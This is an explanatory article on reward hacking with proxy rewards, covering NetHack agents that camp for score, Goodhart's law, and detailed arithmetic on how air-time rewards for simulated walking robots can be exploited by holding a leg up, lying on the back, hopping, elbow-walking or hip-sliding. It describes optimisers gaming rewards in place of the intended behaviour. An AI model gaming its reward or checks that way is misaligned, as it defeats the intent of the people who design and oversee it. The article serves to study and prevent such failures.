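# Reward hacking through proxy rewards: how optimisers exploit a measurable stand-in for the intended behaviour

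## Proxy rewards and what counts as hacking them

Reward hacking is a failure of machines that learn by trial and error. When a designer cannot measure the intended behaviour, or cannot measure it soon enough, they reward the learner for a measurable quantity that usually goes along with it, called a proxy reward. The learner hacks this reward when it finds a way to raise the proxy without producing the behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might therefore push things under the tables, which hides the clutter without making the house tidier.

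### One walking robot

Fifty times a second, a four-legged robot in a physics simulator reads its sensors (joint angles, the tilt of the torso, which feet touch the ground) and sends a command to each motor. The rule that turns readings into commands is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training the robot means adjusting the numbers inside that network. After each command, the simulator computes a number called the reward, which in this example is the robot's forward speed. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends at a time limit, say twenty seconds, or earlier if a termination condition is met, such as the torso hitting the ground.

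The goal of training is to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step between it and the present.

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward two seconds away (a hundred steps) is weighted at 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward ten seconds away at less than 1 per cent. Discounting makes learning more stable, because the distant effects of any one motor command are hard to tell from noise, but it also changes which behaviours score well. In this example, a robot that lunges forward at just over two and a half times walking speed and crashes after one second gets the same return as a robot that walks for the full twenty seconds.

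The optimiser is the procedure that changes the policy to raise the return. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), often used to train walking robots, runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions led to more return than expected, makes those actions more likely, and repeats, keeping each change small. Nothing in this loop refers to walking, so the designer's intent affects the policy only through the reward.

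### Too vague to compute, too rare to learn from

Forward speed is a poor description of good walking, as the crashing robot shows, but a simulator can compute it. Nobody has a formula for good walking, so designers add up quantities they can compute, such as speed, energy use, how upright the torso stays, or how long each foot spends in the air. They hope that a policy that scores well on the total will walk well. Dharna and colleagues mention a suitably polite conversational tone as another goal that is hard to state precisely.

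Other goals are easy to detect but don't work well as rewards on their own. Suppose the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the far side of a field. An untrained network makes it twitch and fall over, so every episode returns zero. No action then looks better than any other, and PPO has nothing to reinforce. The usual solution is to add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for progress along the way.

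NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game played in a text terminal, is a good example of a game with a goal that is rarely reached. The player descends through more than fifty randomly generated levels, takes an amulet from the bottom, carries it back up and offers it to a god, which players call ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game starts in a new dungeon. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) released the interface that most learning agents have since used to play the game. They judged ascension out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future and recommended that researchers compare agents on the in-game score in the meantime. The score depends on how deep the player got, how many monsters died, how much gold the player collected and how much they learned about potions, scrolls and wands, so it rises long before anyone wins. They also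 noted that expert players can win while deliberately keeping the score low, and that training on score alone was probably not enough to solve the game.

According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition therefore learned to "camp", staying on the early levels to kill monsters repeatedly and never heading for the amulet. This works because monsters keep appearing, which makes the first levels a steady source of experience points. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) observed the same of a language-model agent whose developers had told it to stay on the first two levels, though that agent often starved because it didn't have enough corpses to eat. One team in the 2021 competition also estimated that fighting accounts for most of the score.

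*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' report, reports that entries were ranked by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry ascended, so median score decided the ranking. The environment also rotated the starting character, so a team could raise its median by keeping weak characters such as Tourists and Healers alive. The report describes an "intentional restriction" of agents to the top levels, which shows most clearly in two of the neural-network entries. That sounds more like a choice the teams made than something the agents learned. The three best entries overall were hand-coded programs. Programmers as well as learning agents can therefore exploit a goal of this kind if they optimise hard enough, and here people did at least part of the optimising by reading the scoring rule and building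 for it. The organisers likewise conclude that many teams pursued score at the expense of progress towards ascension.

Later work on NetHack has mostly stopped relying on score alone. *MaestroMotif* (2024) compared its agent on navigation and interaction tasks with agents that several other methods had trained to maximise score, and concluded that score does not match what the NetHack community values. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, replaced score with an estimate, based on human games, of how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level, whichever gives the higher figure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports both score and the BALROG estimate. The BALROG estimate is a better measure than score, but it is still a proxy. Camping raises experience, so an agent trained on the estimate would also have some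 reason to camp.

Ascension is also less rare than it was. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026, at its third attempt, and believes this to be the first win by a language-model agent. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, a post on their company's blog, call the earlier machine wins lucky and narrow. They claim, using the company's own figure, that the search built by the company, Antithesis, finds a winning line in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons within five minutes. Still, how rare a goal is depends on the system looking for it, so one that already knows the game's rules and tricks may not need the proxy that a network starting from random key presses needs.

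### Goodhart's law, and three names for one problem

The NetHack story is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* attributes the more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

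Goodhart's own wording is the more useful of the two because it identifies the regularity as what breaks down. In NetHack, people who play well tend to score well, but that correlation comes from games in which people were trying to win. Once someone plays for points instead, there is no reason for it to hold.

Machine-learning researchers have several names for the same problem. "Reward hacking" spread with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, and describes what the learner does. Victoria Krakovna has kept a public list of examples of "specification gaming" since 2018. Her term also covers evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function, but she limits it to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. "Reward misspecification", from the title of a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, describes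 the designer's mistake. The distinction occasionally matters, because a reward can be badly misspecified for years without being hacked if the optimiser is too weak to find the flaw.

### Telling a hack from a failure to learn

Krakovna excludes solutions that are merely poor, but applying that exclusion requires a test, because a poor solution and a reward hack can look identical on video. Reinforcement learning often fails for ordinary reasons, such as too little training, a bad learning rate or an unlucky random seed. A robot that lies on its back and waves its legs may have found an exploit or may have learned nothing.

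To test whether the proxy reward or the optimiser is at fault, we can take a policy that shows the intended behaviour and score it on the same proxy. If it earns more than the learned policy, the proxy ranks the two correctly and the optimiser failed to find the better one. If the learned policy earns as much or more, the reward is at fault, and further training is unlikely to help. A well-known boat-racing agent is a clear example of the second case. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over without finishing the race, and Dharna and colleagues recount that it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

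VLM-RM provides an example of a failure that looks like reward hacking but probably comes from poor optimisation. The method trains simulated humanoids on a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. The designer describes a pose, such as kneeling, and the humanoid earns more the closer its rendered image comes to that description. The humanoids often took up the pose and then fell over. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether they were collecting their reward at one moment and then had nothing left to gain, which would have been a textbook hack. The developers answered that the reward arrives at every time step and that a policy which stayed in the pose would have earned more, so they blamed the optimisation. They also noted that the CLIP reward typically drops within an episode when the humanoid falls. This is weaker than the full test, since they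 had no steady policy to compare, but it is good evidence because holding the pose would have kept the reward at its level before the fall. The humanoids also fell less when training began with short episodes and moved to longer ones with the reward unchanged, which fits the developers' explanation.

NetHack is a surprisingly poor example of reward hacking by the same test. Hambro and colleagues found an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 winning human games, while the winning entry in their competition had a median score of 5,300. The lowest possible score for a player who ascends, 12,200, is still more than twice that median. A policy that reliably ascended would have scored higher on the proxy than every agent that camped, so by this standard camping is a failure to optimise the proxy.

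That answer is incomplete, though. No team in 2021 could build an agent that ascends, so they could either keep a weak Tourist upstairs or send it down to die. Among the policies within reach, the score plausibly favoured the one that made no progress. The score can also misrank games at the high end. About one in twenty of the winning program's Valkyries, a strong character, passed 30,000 points, more than a minimal ascension earns, without coming anywhere near a win. Camping looks like a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy that wins the game would score far higher. The answer to the test therefore depends on which policies are compared, and it helps to state whether that means all of them or only those the optimiser had some chance of finding.

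### When the reward is not the problem

Some exploits rely on a bug in the simulator rather than a flaw in the reward. Suppose the physics engine handles contact badly, so that a foot pressed hard enough into the floor is thrown out again at enormous speed. The walking robot will learn to press, even though its reward still measures forward speed correctly. Something like this happened in the Atari game Q*bert, where an agent found a bug that makes the platforms blink and awards millions of points. Running the behaviour again in a corrected simulator, or on a real robot, distinguishes the two cases, because only an exploit of the reward will still work. Dharna and colleagues treat them separately, but many authors call both reward hacking, and a single project can run into one after the other. In their StarCraft example, the agents first exploited the reward and then, after the designers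 had patched it, exploited a bug in the simulator.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a flag, and the flag is at the north end of the room in every training episode, then walking to the flag and walking north earn the same reward, and nothing in training favours the first over the second. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. It can be distinguished from hacking by continuing to compute the reward, which falls when an agent runs past the coin but stays high during a successful hack.

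## How a reward for time off the ground works and how it is exploited

A reward for speed alone gives a robot no incentive to lift its feet properly. Lifting a leg takes torque, which designers usually penalise, so training often settles on quick, low steps that barely clear the floor. To discourage this shuffling, designers add a reward for air time, which is how long a foot has been off the ground. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, a guide to training the humanoid robot Asimov, gives this reason for its air-time reward.

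Air time is easy to compute from contact sensors. Whether rewarding it leads to good walking depends on when the robot receives the reward, and small differences in the formula favour very different behaviours.

### A reward with nine terms

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal by running thousands of simulated copies at once. They used PPO, which Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, still call the de facto standard for legged robots. The policy received a commanded speed and heading, and controlled the robot at 50 steps a second in episodes of up to 20 seconds. The reward was a weighted sum of nine terms.

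| Term | Value at each control step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1 dt |
| Turning speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 0.5 dt |
| Vertical speed | −(vertical speed)² | 4 dt |
| Roll and pitch | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 dt |
| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint velocities)² | 0.001 dt |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 dt |
| Changes in motor commands | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 dt |
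| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 dt |
| Feet air time | sum over the feet of (air time − 0.5) | 2 dt |

Here dt is the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds. Multiplying by dt turns the weights into points per second, so a robot that matches the commanded speed earns one point a second from the first term, or 20 over a full episode. A robot that is half a metre per second off earns 37 per cent of that, and one that is a metre per second off earns about 2 per cent.

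Rudin and colleagues included the air-time term to encourage longer steps, which they found more visually appealing. The term is therefore a proxy for how the gait looks. They did not prescribe a gait, so the policy could earn the air-time reward in any way.

The idealised sums below include only the air-time term, leave out the effort of holding a leg up, and assume that the robot can carry out each behaviour without falling.

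### A flat rate for every second in the air

The simplest version gives the robot one point per second for each foot off the ground. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs take turns on the ground. If each foot is down half the time, two feet are in the air on average, so the robot earns two points per second. A robot standing still earns nothing, as the designer would want.

A robot lying on its back with its legs in the air earns 4 points a second. That is twice what the trot earns and the highest rate the formula allows, so if this were the robot's only reward, further training would not bring it back to trotting.

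The flat rate doesn't favour long steps. A trot with steps of a tenth of a second earns the same 2 points as one with steps of a full second, because the total time in the air is the same. To get longer steps, a designer has to make one long step worth more than two steps half as long. One way is to subtract a threshold from each step's air time, as Rudin and colleagues did.

### The formula as printed

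The air-time term in the table reads, at every control step,

$$r_{\text{air}} = 2\,dt \sum_{\text{feet}} (t_{\text{air}} - 0.5)$$

A foot that has been up for less than half a second has a negative value and a foot that has been up for longer has a positive one. The sum runs at every control step, however, so a foot that stays up earns more with each step that passes. After T seconds in the air it has earned

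$$2\int_0^T (t - 0.5)\,dt = T^2 - T$$

A foot that stays up for the whole 20 seconds therefore earns 380 points, while perfect speed tracking earns at most 20. The three feet on the ground have an air time of zero and each lose one point a second, 60 in all, which leaves the robot with 320. Standing on all four feet loses 80 points, so keeping one foot up scores 400 more than standing still.

An ordinary trot loses points. If each foot spends s seconds in the air and then s seconds on the ground, its air time averages s/4 over the cycle, and it earns s/2 − 1 points a second. When s is 0.3, the four feet together lose 3.4 points a second, or 68 over an episode. To break even, the robot would have to hold each foot up for two seconds every step.

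Discounting reduces the exploit's advantage but doesn't remove it. With the discount factor that Rudin and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 per step, lifting one foot for good is worth about 8 points at the start of an episode, while perfect speed tracking is worth about 2. The exploit is also easy to find, because a foot that has just left the ground already earns slightly more than a planted one, and the difference grows the longer it stays up. The robot never has to accept a lower reward first.

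A robot could earn both the speed reward and the reward for time off the ground by hobbling on three legs at the commanded speed with the fourth leg tucked up. This makes the exploit worse, because the speed reward doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### Payment at touchdown

The printed formula probably leaves out a condition. Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023), in *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, give the same expression with the same half-second threshold, but multiply it by an indicator that equals one only when a foot makes first contact with the ground after a swing. The robot then receives a single payment at the end of each swing:

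$$r_{\text{air}} = \sum_{\text{feet}} (t_{\text{air}} - 0.5)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{first contact}]$$

LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the documentation for a fork of the code that Rudin and colleagues released, shows how such a payment works in practice, with a threshold of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. Each foot has a timer. At every control step the code does the following:

1. It counts a foot as touching the ground if the vertical contact force exceeds 1 newton, at this step or the one before. The look back keeps a one-step flicker in the simulated contact from counting as a footstep.
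2. If a foot is touching the ground and its timer is above zero, the foot has just landed.
3. It adds dt to every timer.
4. For each foot that has just landed, it adds the timer minus 0.3 to the reward.
5. It sets the whole reward to zero if the commanded speed is 0.2 metres per second or less, so that a robot with orders to stand has no reason to step.
6. It resets the timers of all feet that are touching the ground.

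With the half-second threshold, a step that lasts 0.3 seconds earns −0.2 before weighting, and one that lasts 0.8 seconds earns 0.3. A robot standing still earns 0 because it never lands a foot. A foot that goes up and never comes down also earns 0, so the robot no longer gets a large reward for holding a leg in the air.

The following table compares the three versions over 20 seconds. The touchdown column uses the half-second threshold and Rudin and colleagues' weight of 2 dt.

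| Behaviour | Flat rate | Printed formula | Payment at touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, each foot 0.3 s up, 0.3 s down | 40 | −68 | −1.1 |
| Trot, each foot 0.8 s up, 0.8 s down | 40 | −48 | 0.6 |
| Standing on four feet | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| One foot up throughout, three down | 20 | 320 | 0 |
| Lying on its back | 80 | 1,520 | 0 |

Of these versions, only the one that gives the reward at touchdown scores a trot above both lying down and holding up a leg, and only if the trot is slow. A quick trot scores lower than standing still, so a robot that takes short steps can improve its score either by taking longer ones, as the designer intended, or by not lifting its feet. The same holds for each leg separately. A leg that drags along the ground scores 0, while a leg that takes proper steps shorter than the threshold loses points, so the reward slightly favours dragging the leg over taking such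 steps, even though it was meant to stop shuffling.

Another, less obvious exploit is to keep a foot up nearly all the time and land as rarely as possible. This maximises the foot's total reward over an episode, which equals the time it spent in completed swings minus half a second for every landing. A foot that stays up for 19.9 seconds and taps the ground just before the end earns about 0.8 points, more than all four feet of the slow trot together. A learner that discounts at 0.99 per step would give very little weight to a reward so far away, so its best pattern is to hold the foot up for about 1.6 seconds, tap the floor, and lift it again. Moving the reward to touchdown therefore limits the exploit of holding a foot up, but doesn't eliminate it entirely.

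### How scaling by the time step shrinks the payment

These amounts are small because LeggedGym-Ex multiplies every weight by dt before training starts. According to its documentation, this makes rewards independent of the time step. That is true for a reward given at every step, because halving the time step doubles the number of rewards and halves each one, so the total stays the same.

The air-time reward is given once per touchdown, regardless of the simulator's time step. Multiplying it by dt, the length of a control step, makes it 50 times smaller at 50 control steps a second and 100 times smaller at 100. Under the weights in Rudin and colleagues' table, the slow trot earns 0.03 points a second from air time, against 1 point a second for perfect speed tracking. A term this small has only a slight influence on behaviour, and exploiting it adds little reward. A designer who doesn't know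 about the scaling may conclude that the term does nothing and raise its weight a great deal, which increases the reward from exploiting it by the same factor.

In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) give the air-time reward a weight of 1.0 and every other term a weight of 0.2 or less. The robot receives the air-time reward at touchdown, and they explain that it needs the higher weight because it is the only sparse term.

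The LeggedGym-Ex documentation's section on avoiding reward hacking gives an example in which the added condition misses its purpose. The guide warns that a reward for forward speed lets a robot stand still, and recommends also requiring "active stepping". However, the corrected code multiplies the robot's speed by a check on whether the commanded speed is above 0.1. The trainer sets the commanded speed, so the check does not depend on what the robot's feet do.

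### What the other terms rule out

Training uses the sum of all the reward terms, so exploiting one term may lose too much reward in another. Lying down is the clearest example, because Rudin and colleagues end an episode as soon as the robot's base, its main body, touches the ground. A robot that rolls onto its back would collect air-time reward for a moment and then lose everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

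This termination condition applies only to the base. Each knee or shank contact counts as a collision, with a penalty of 0.001 points a second. Under the flat rate, a robot that crawled on its knees with all four feet in the air would therefore earn the full air-time reward of 4 points a second and lose 0.004 points a second to collisions. Torque and joint penalties might discourage crawling, but nothing in the table rules it out, and other robots have learned to move on their elbows or hips.

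Ending the episode when the robot falls can also encourage falling if the robot loses points by staying up. Under the printed formula, a robot with a perfect quick trot loses 3.4 points a second on air time and gains at most 1.5 for following its commands, so its total after 20 seconds is −38. None of the nine terms penalises the fall itself, so a robot that crashes in the first second scores higher than one that trots perfectly. LeggedGym-Ex has an optional setting that raises any negative total to zero at each step, which removes this reason to fall.

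Hopping is another way to collect air time, because it gets all the feet off the ground at once. Physics makes it expensive. While no foot touches the ground the body follows the path of a thrown ball, so a hop that lasts 0.6 seconds needs a take-off speed of

$$v_0 = 9.81 \times 0.3 \approx 2.9 \text{ m/s}$$

and raises the body by 44 centimetres. The vertical-speed penalty for the flight alone is then

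$$4\int_0^{0.6} v_z^2\,dt = 4 \times \frac{v_0^2 \times 0.6}{3} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

The four landings earn 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 points at touchdown without dt and 0.016 with it. Under the printed formula, the hop is worth 1.4 points more than standing for the same 0.6 seconds. In every version, the penalty far outweighs the air-time reward. Raising negative totals to zero would greatly reduce the penalty, because the robot could lose no more than the reward it would otherwise have earned for following commands. That loss could still be up to 0.9 points over the hop, many times more than the 0.016 points earned for air time.

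The same vertical-speed penalty is less effective against small bounces. Suppose a robot under the flat rate bounces with 0.1 seconds in the air and 0.05 seconds on the ground. Its feet are up two-thirds of the time, and it earns 0.67 points a second more than it would by trotting. The bounce is just over a centimetre high. If the legs push evenly while they are on the ground, the penalty is about 0.3 points a second, so the bounce still earns more than a trot. A larger bounce, with 0.3 seconds in the air and 0.1 seconds on the ground, gains 1 point a second but loses nearly 3 to the penalty. By itself, then, the penalty would replace high hops with fast, low ones. Whether the low hops would still earn more than a trot after the penalties on joint motion and on changes in the motor commands depends on the robot.

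### Dragging legs and hopping bipeds

ANYmal always learned to trot, but Rudin and colleagues report that the gait often had flaws, such as a dragging leg or a body carried too high or too low, and that they had to tune the reward weights before the policy was fit for the real robot. These results fit a reward given at touchdown much better than the printed formula. If they had trained on the printed formula, holding a leg permanently in the air would have earned by far the most reward, and a regular trot would be hard to explain. A reward given at touchdown slightly favours a dragging leg whenever the steps are short. The agreement is only suggestive, because a leg can also drag for reasons unrelated to air time, including the penalties on torque and joint motion.

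Rudin and colleagues applied the same method to Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, and found that it needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. They don't describe how Cassie moved without this reward.

Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei say more explicitly that they paired the air-time reward with a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground to stop the policy from simply jumping. They trained a simulated Cassie in two stages. In the first, a gait clock (a fixed timetable for when each foot should be up or down) taught it to walk on flat ground. The air-time reward gave more stable gaits on rough terrain but slowed learning, so they replaced the clock with it only once the robot could walk.

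The weights suggest that the single-foot reward had more influence than the air-time reward. At 40 control steps a second, the single-foot reward can give up to 4 points a second, while a walk with 0.7-second swings earns about 0.3 points a second from air time.

The air-time reward probably does not explain the jumping, because long steps are an easier way to score on it than hops. The reward is given at touchdown, and a two-footed hop gains points only if it lasts longer than the threshold. With a threshold of half a second, the robot has to jump more than 31 centimetres high, and every lower hop loses points. A walking robot can keep one foot up for any length of time while it stands on the other.

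Results from another biped support this. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues trained Digit, a humanoid by the same manufacturer as Cassie, starting with three reward terms and adding others one at a time. The first three measured how well the robot followed its commands for speed, heading and upright posture. With only these terms, and no reward for air time, Digit learned to move by jumping with both feet. Jumping satisfied the commands, and the reward did not distinguish it from walking.

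They found five changes that each cured the hopping when added to these three terms:

- a reward for keeping the body at a constant height
- a gait clock
- a reward for transitions in foot contact
- a reward for having a single foot on the ground
- different settings for the exploration noise, the random variation that training adds to the robot's movements

The last of these fixes does not change the reward, so walking must have been possible under the original three terms, and whether the robot found it depended partly on how it searched. Digit's hopping may therefore be a failure of optimisation rather than a hack, though only comparing the returns of hopping and walking policies would settle this. The other four fixes change the reward, and they work whether or not hopping originally had the higher return.

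Van Marum and colleagues preferred the single-foot reward because it was the most reliable, restricted the gait least and needed no tuning. It adds the same amount at every time step when exactly one foot is on the ground. In a normal walk, both feet are briefly down as weight shifts between them, so the reward has a grace period and continues for 0.2 seconds after the robot was last on one foot. A robot that hops with both feet leaving and landing together is never on one foot, so it earns none of this reward.

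This reward also has gaps. A robot balancing on one leg earns the full reward, although it loses the reward for following a command to move. A hop in which the feet land one control step apart would also count as single contact for that step, and the grace period would extend this to a fifth of a second. The gaps seem not to have mattered in training, since the reward reliably led to walking.

For standing, they decided against rewarding the robot for having both feet down. That would have penalised the quick step that keeps a robot from falling after a push. It would also have encouraged the robot to stop in the closest stance, even if another was more stable. Instead, they made the foot-contact reward constant during a command to stand, and relied on the other reward terms to encourage the robot to stand still.

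They added air time to the reward only later, to slow the steps down. Each landing subtracts 0.4 points and adds one point for each second the foot was in the air, which is the touchdown formula with a threshold of 0.4. Without this term, they found the policies' steps too frequent. They suspect that fast stepping is a local optimum where training is likely to end up, but they can't tell whether such flaws of style come from the reward or from the algorithm's failure to optimise it.

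### A robot that stopped stepping

A user of the robot-training software Isaac Lab reported in the GitHub discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward* that their four-legged robot had learned something close to pronking, a gait in which all four legs push off together. The robot barely lifted its feet, but the gait worked well enough to transfer to a real robot. When the user added the air-time reward to get a proper trot, the policy no longer learned to step at all in simulation.

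Isaac Lab's air-time function also checks for first contact, as a copy of the code in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* shows. According to its description, the reward helps ensure that the robot lifts its feet and takes steps. The arithmetic may explain the opposite result, because an untrained robot's first steps are short and lose points, while standing still loses none. Raising the weight, which the user tried, increases the penalty for each short step.

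This explanation is incomplete, because the user also lowered the threshold, which should have reduced the penalty for short steps, and that didn't help either. The user points out that reward settings from published work with older software don't carry over to Isaac Lab, so some other setting may be responsible. The cause has not been established, so this anecdote can't show that the air-time reward was at fault.

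### Putting a cap on air time

Some later designs limit how much reward a single swing can earn. Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a Digit that went on to complete more than four miles of hiking trails around Berkeley. Their air-time term adds, at every step,

$$r_{\text{air}} = \min(t_{\text{air}},\ t_{\text{last}},\ 0.75)$$

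where t_air is the duration of the current swing so far and t_last is the duration of the swing before it. There is no threshold to subtract, so short steps earn a little instead of losing points, and a robot has no reason to stop stepping to avoid a loss. Longer steps still earn more per second, because the reward climbs throughout the swing.

The 0.75-second limit stops the reward from growing indefinitely, which removes the main incentive the printed formula gives for holding a foot up. The comparison with the previous swing discourages limping. In a normal walk the previous swing belongs to the other foot, so if the left foot takes a step of 0.1 seconds, a long step with the right foot earns reward at a rate of no more than 0.1.

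A robot can still earn reward by holding one foot up. After its other foot has swung for 0.75 seconds, it could stand on that foot and collect 0.75 at every step, while a robot that walks with 0.75-second swings collects half that on average. Two other parts of the reward discourage this, because the robot loses its reward for following the commanded speed and is penalised when its feet stray from a prescribed path.

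The cap also didn't guarantee an even gait. Radosavovic and colleagues used the same rewards and terrain to train one policy from scratch and another that had first learned from recorded walking. The policy trained from scratch had a lopsided gait and dragged its left leg, even though the reward included a separate term for symmetry. The pretrained policy walked evenly, coped better with rough ground and pushes, and followed its speed commands more closely. Dragging a leg was therefore unlikely to be the best the robot could do under this reward, which suggests that the policy trained from scratch was stuck in a local optimum.

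*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its four-legged robot weighs over 300 kilograms and walks at one metre per second. While the robot is commanded to move, each foot earns reward in proportion to its time in the air, up to a limit of 0.2 seconds, and earns nothing once the swing has lasted 0.25 seconds. The same rule applies to time on the ground, so a foot that stays in the air, stays planted or drags along the floor stops earning reward after 0.25 seconds. Over 20 seconds, such a foot earns about one-eightieth as much as one that alternates between air and ground every 0.25 seconds.

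This prevents both of the easy solutions that the earlier formulas allowed, which were to keep a foot in the air or never lift it, but the designer now decides how fast the robot should step. Phases much longer or shorter than a quarter of a second earn less, so the term works rather like a gait clock without a fixed starting time.

A reward for time off the ground doesn't rule out hopping. If a four-legged robot keeps all its feet in the air together for a quarter of a second, then on the ground together for a quarter of a second, it earns exactly as much as it would by trotting. Lee and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for every step on which no foot touches the ground.

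Good steps in simulation didn't ensure good steps on the real machine. When the researchers trained a policy with a stiff approximation of the motors instead of their detailed model of the hydraulics, the robot didn't lift its legs far enough over uneven ground. They attribute this to the controller's stiffness rather than the reward.

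## Robots that walked without their feet, fell instead of running or somersaulted instead of jumping

If a robot is rewarded at a constant rate for the time its feet spend in the air, it gets the most reward by keeping every foot off the ground. Two simulated robots have travelled this way, one on its elbows and the other on its hips, although a designer might expect the reward for speed to rule out such a seemingly hopeless way to move.

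### Walking on elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They gave it a large stock of different gaits before anything broke. When a leg failed, the robot tried promising gaits from the stock until one worked, which took about a minute in tests on the physical robot.

The stock came from a simulation, in which 36 numbers described how the joints swing in each gait. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites filled it as follows:

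1. It simulates a gait and records the robot's speed and the share of time that each of the six feet touches the ground.
2. It files the gait in a slot that matches those six shares.
3. If the slot already holds a gait, it keeps the faster of the two.
4. It makes small random changes to a stored gait and starts again.

With five levels of contact for each foot, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 slots. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

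One slot was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team thought this slot was impossible to fill. MAP-Elites filled it, and the video showed a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to count only the settled gait, so any foot contact before the flip didn't matter.

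MAP-Elites compares a gait only with others in the same slot of its map. The elbow gait could therefore enter the map by being faster than other gaits that kept all six feet off the ground, even if it was slower than gaits that used the feet.

Lehman and colleagues mention no repair, and Cully and colleagues had little reason to make one. Lehman's group lists elbow walking among the valid solutions that went beyond what researchers expected, separately from the cases where someone chose a bad measure. That seems right, because Cully's team wanted variety, and a robot with six damaged feet would need a gait like this. When the team removed one leg from the physical robot, it found a replacement gait among those that used that leg least.

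### Sliding on hips

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar search for a varied collection of good gaits on a simulated humanoid, using PPO to improve the policies. Their task score rewards forward progress and stability and penalises energy use. They sorted the policies by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. One fast policy jumps along with its left foot down 30 per cent of the time and its right foot 22 per cent.

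The humanoid task normally ends an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and also helps PPO, which scores each action by the rewards that follow it. If the episode continued after a robot walked well for ten seconds and then fell, the energy penalties for thrashing on the floor would count against the good steps that came before.

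Batra and colleagues removed the height limit to see which gaits their algorithm would find. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had assumed the humanoid could not reach zero foot contact. It immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and keeping each foot's contact near zero.

Sliding is probably the easier skill because a humanoid on the floor doesn't have to balance. An upright one has to coordinate 17 motor commands to keep its balance, and one bad step can end the run. The height limit had prevented sliding by ending every episode in which the robot started to lie down, and restoring the limit would prevent it again. Dharna and colleagues don't report any other repair.

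They do class the hip slider with agents that exploit bugs in a physics engine, but nothing in their account points to a bug. The sliding may have depended on unrealistic friction between the hips and the floor, but finding out would require a more accurate simulator or a real robot.

### Foot contact as a label and as a reward

Both searches used foot contact to sort gaits, and neither had the goal of keeping the feet off the ground. The two robots show that a reward for air time has solutions other than walking, because a robot can get around with its feet in the air. They don't show what happens when an optimiser maximises that reward. Whether training on air time would produce this posture depends on whether the optimiser finds it and whether it still earns more than walking once every other reward term is counted.

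The humanoid needs a qualification, because its algorithm did use foot contact in a reward for part of the time. To move towards empty parts of the collection, it trains the policy with PPO on a weighted sum:

$$r = c_0 f + c_1 \delta_{\text{left}} + c_2 \delta_{\text{right}}$$

Here f is the task reward, and each δ is 1 when that foot touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't. The weights c₁ and c₂ can be negative. If both are, the robot loses reward for every moment it has a foot on the ground, which gives it the same incentive as a fixed reward per unit of time in the air. PPO may well have trained the hip slider on such a reward for a while.

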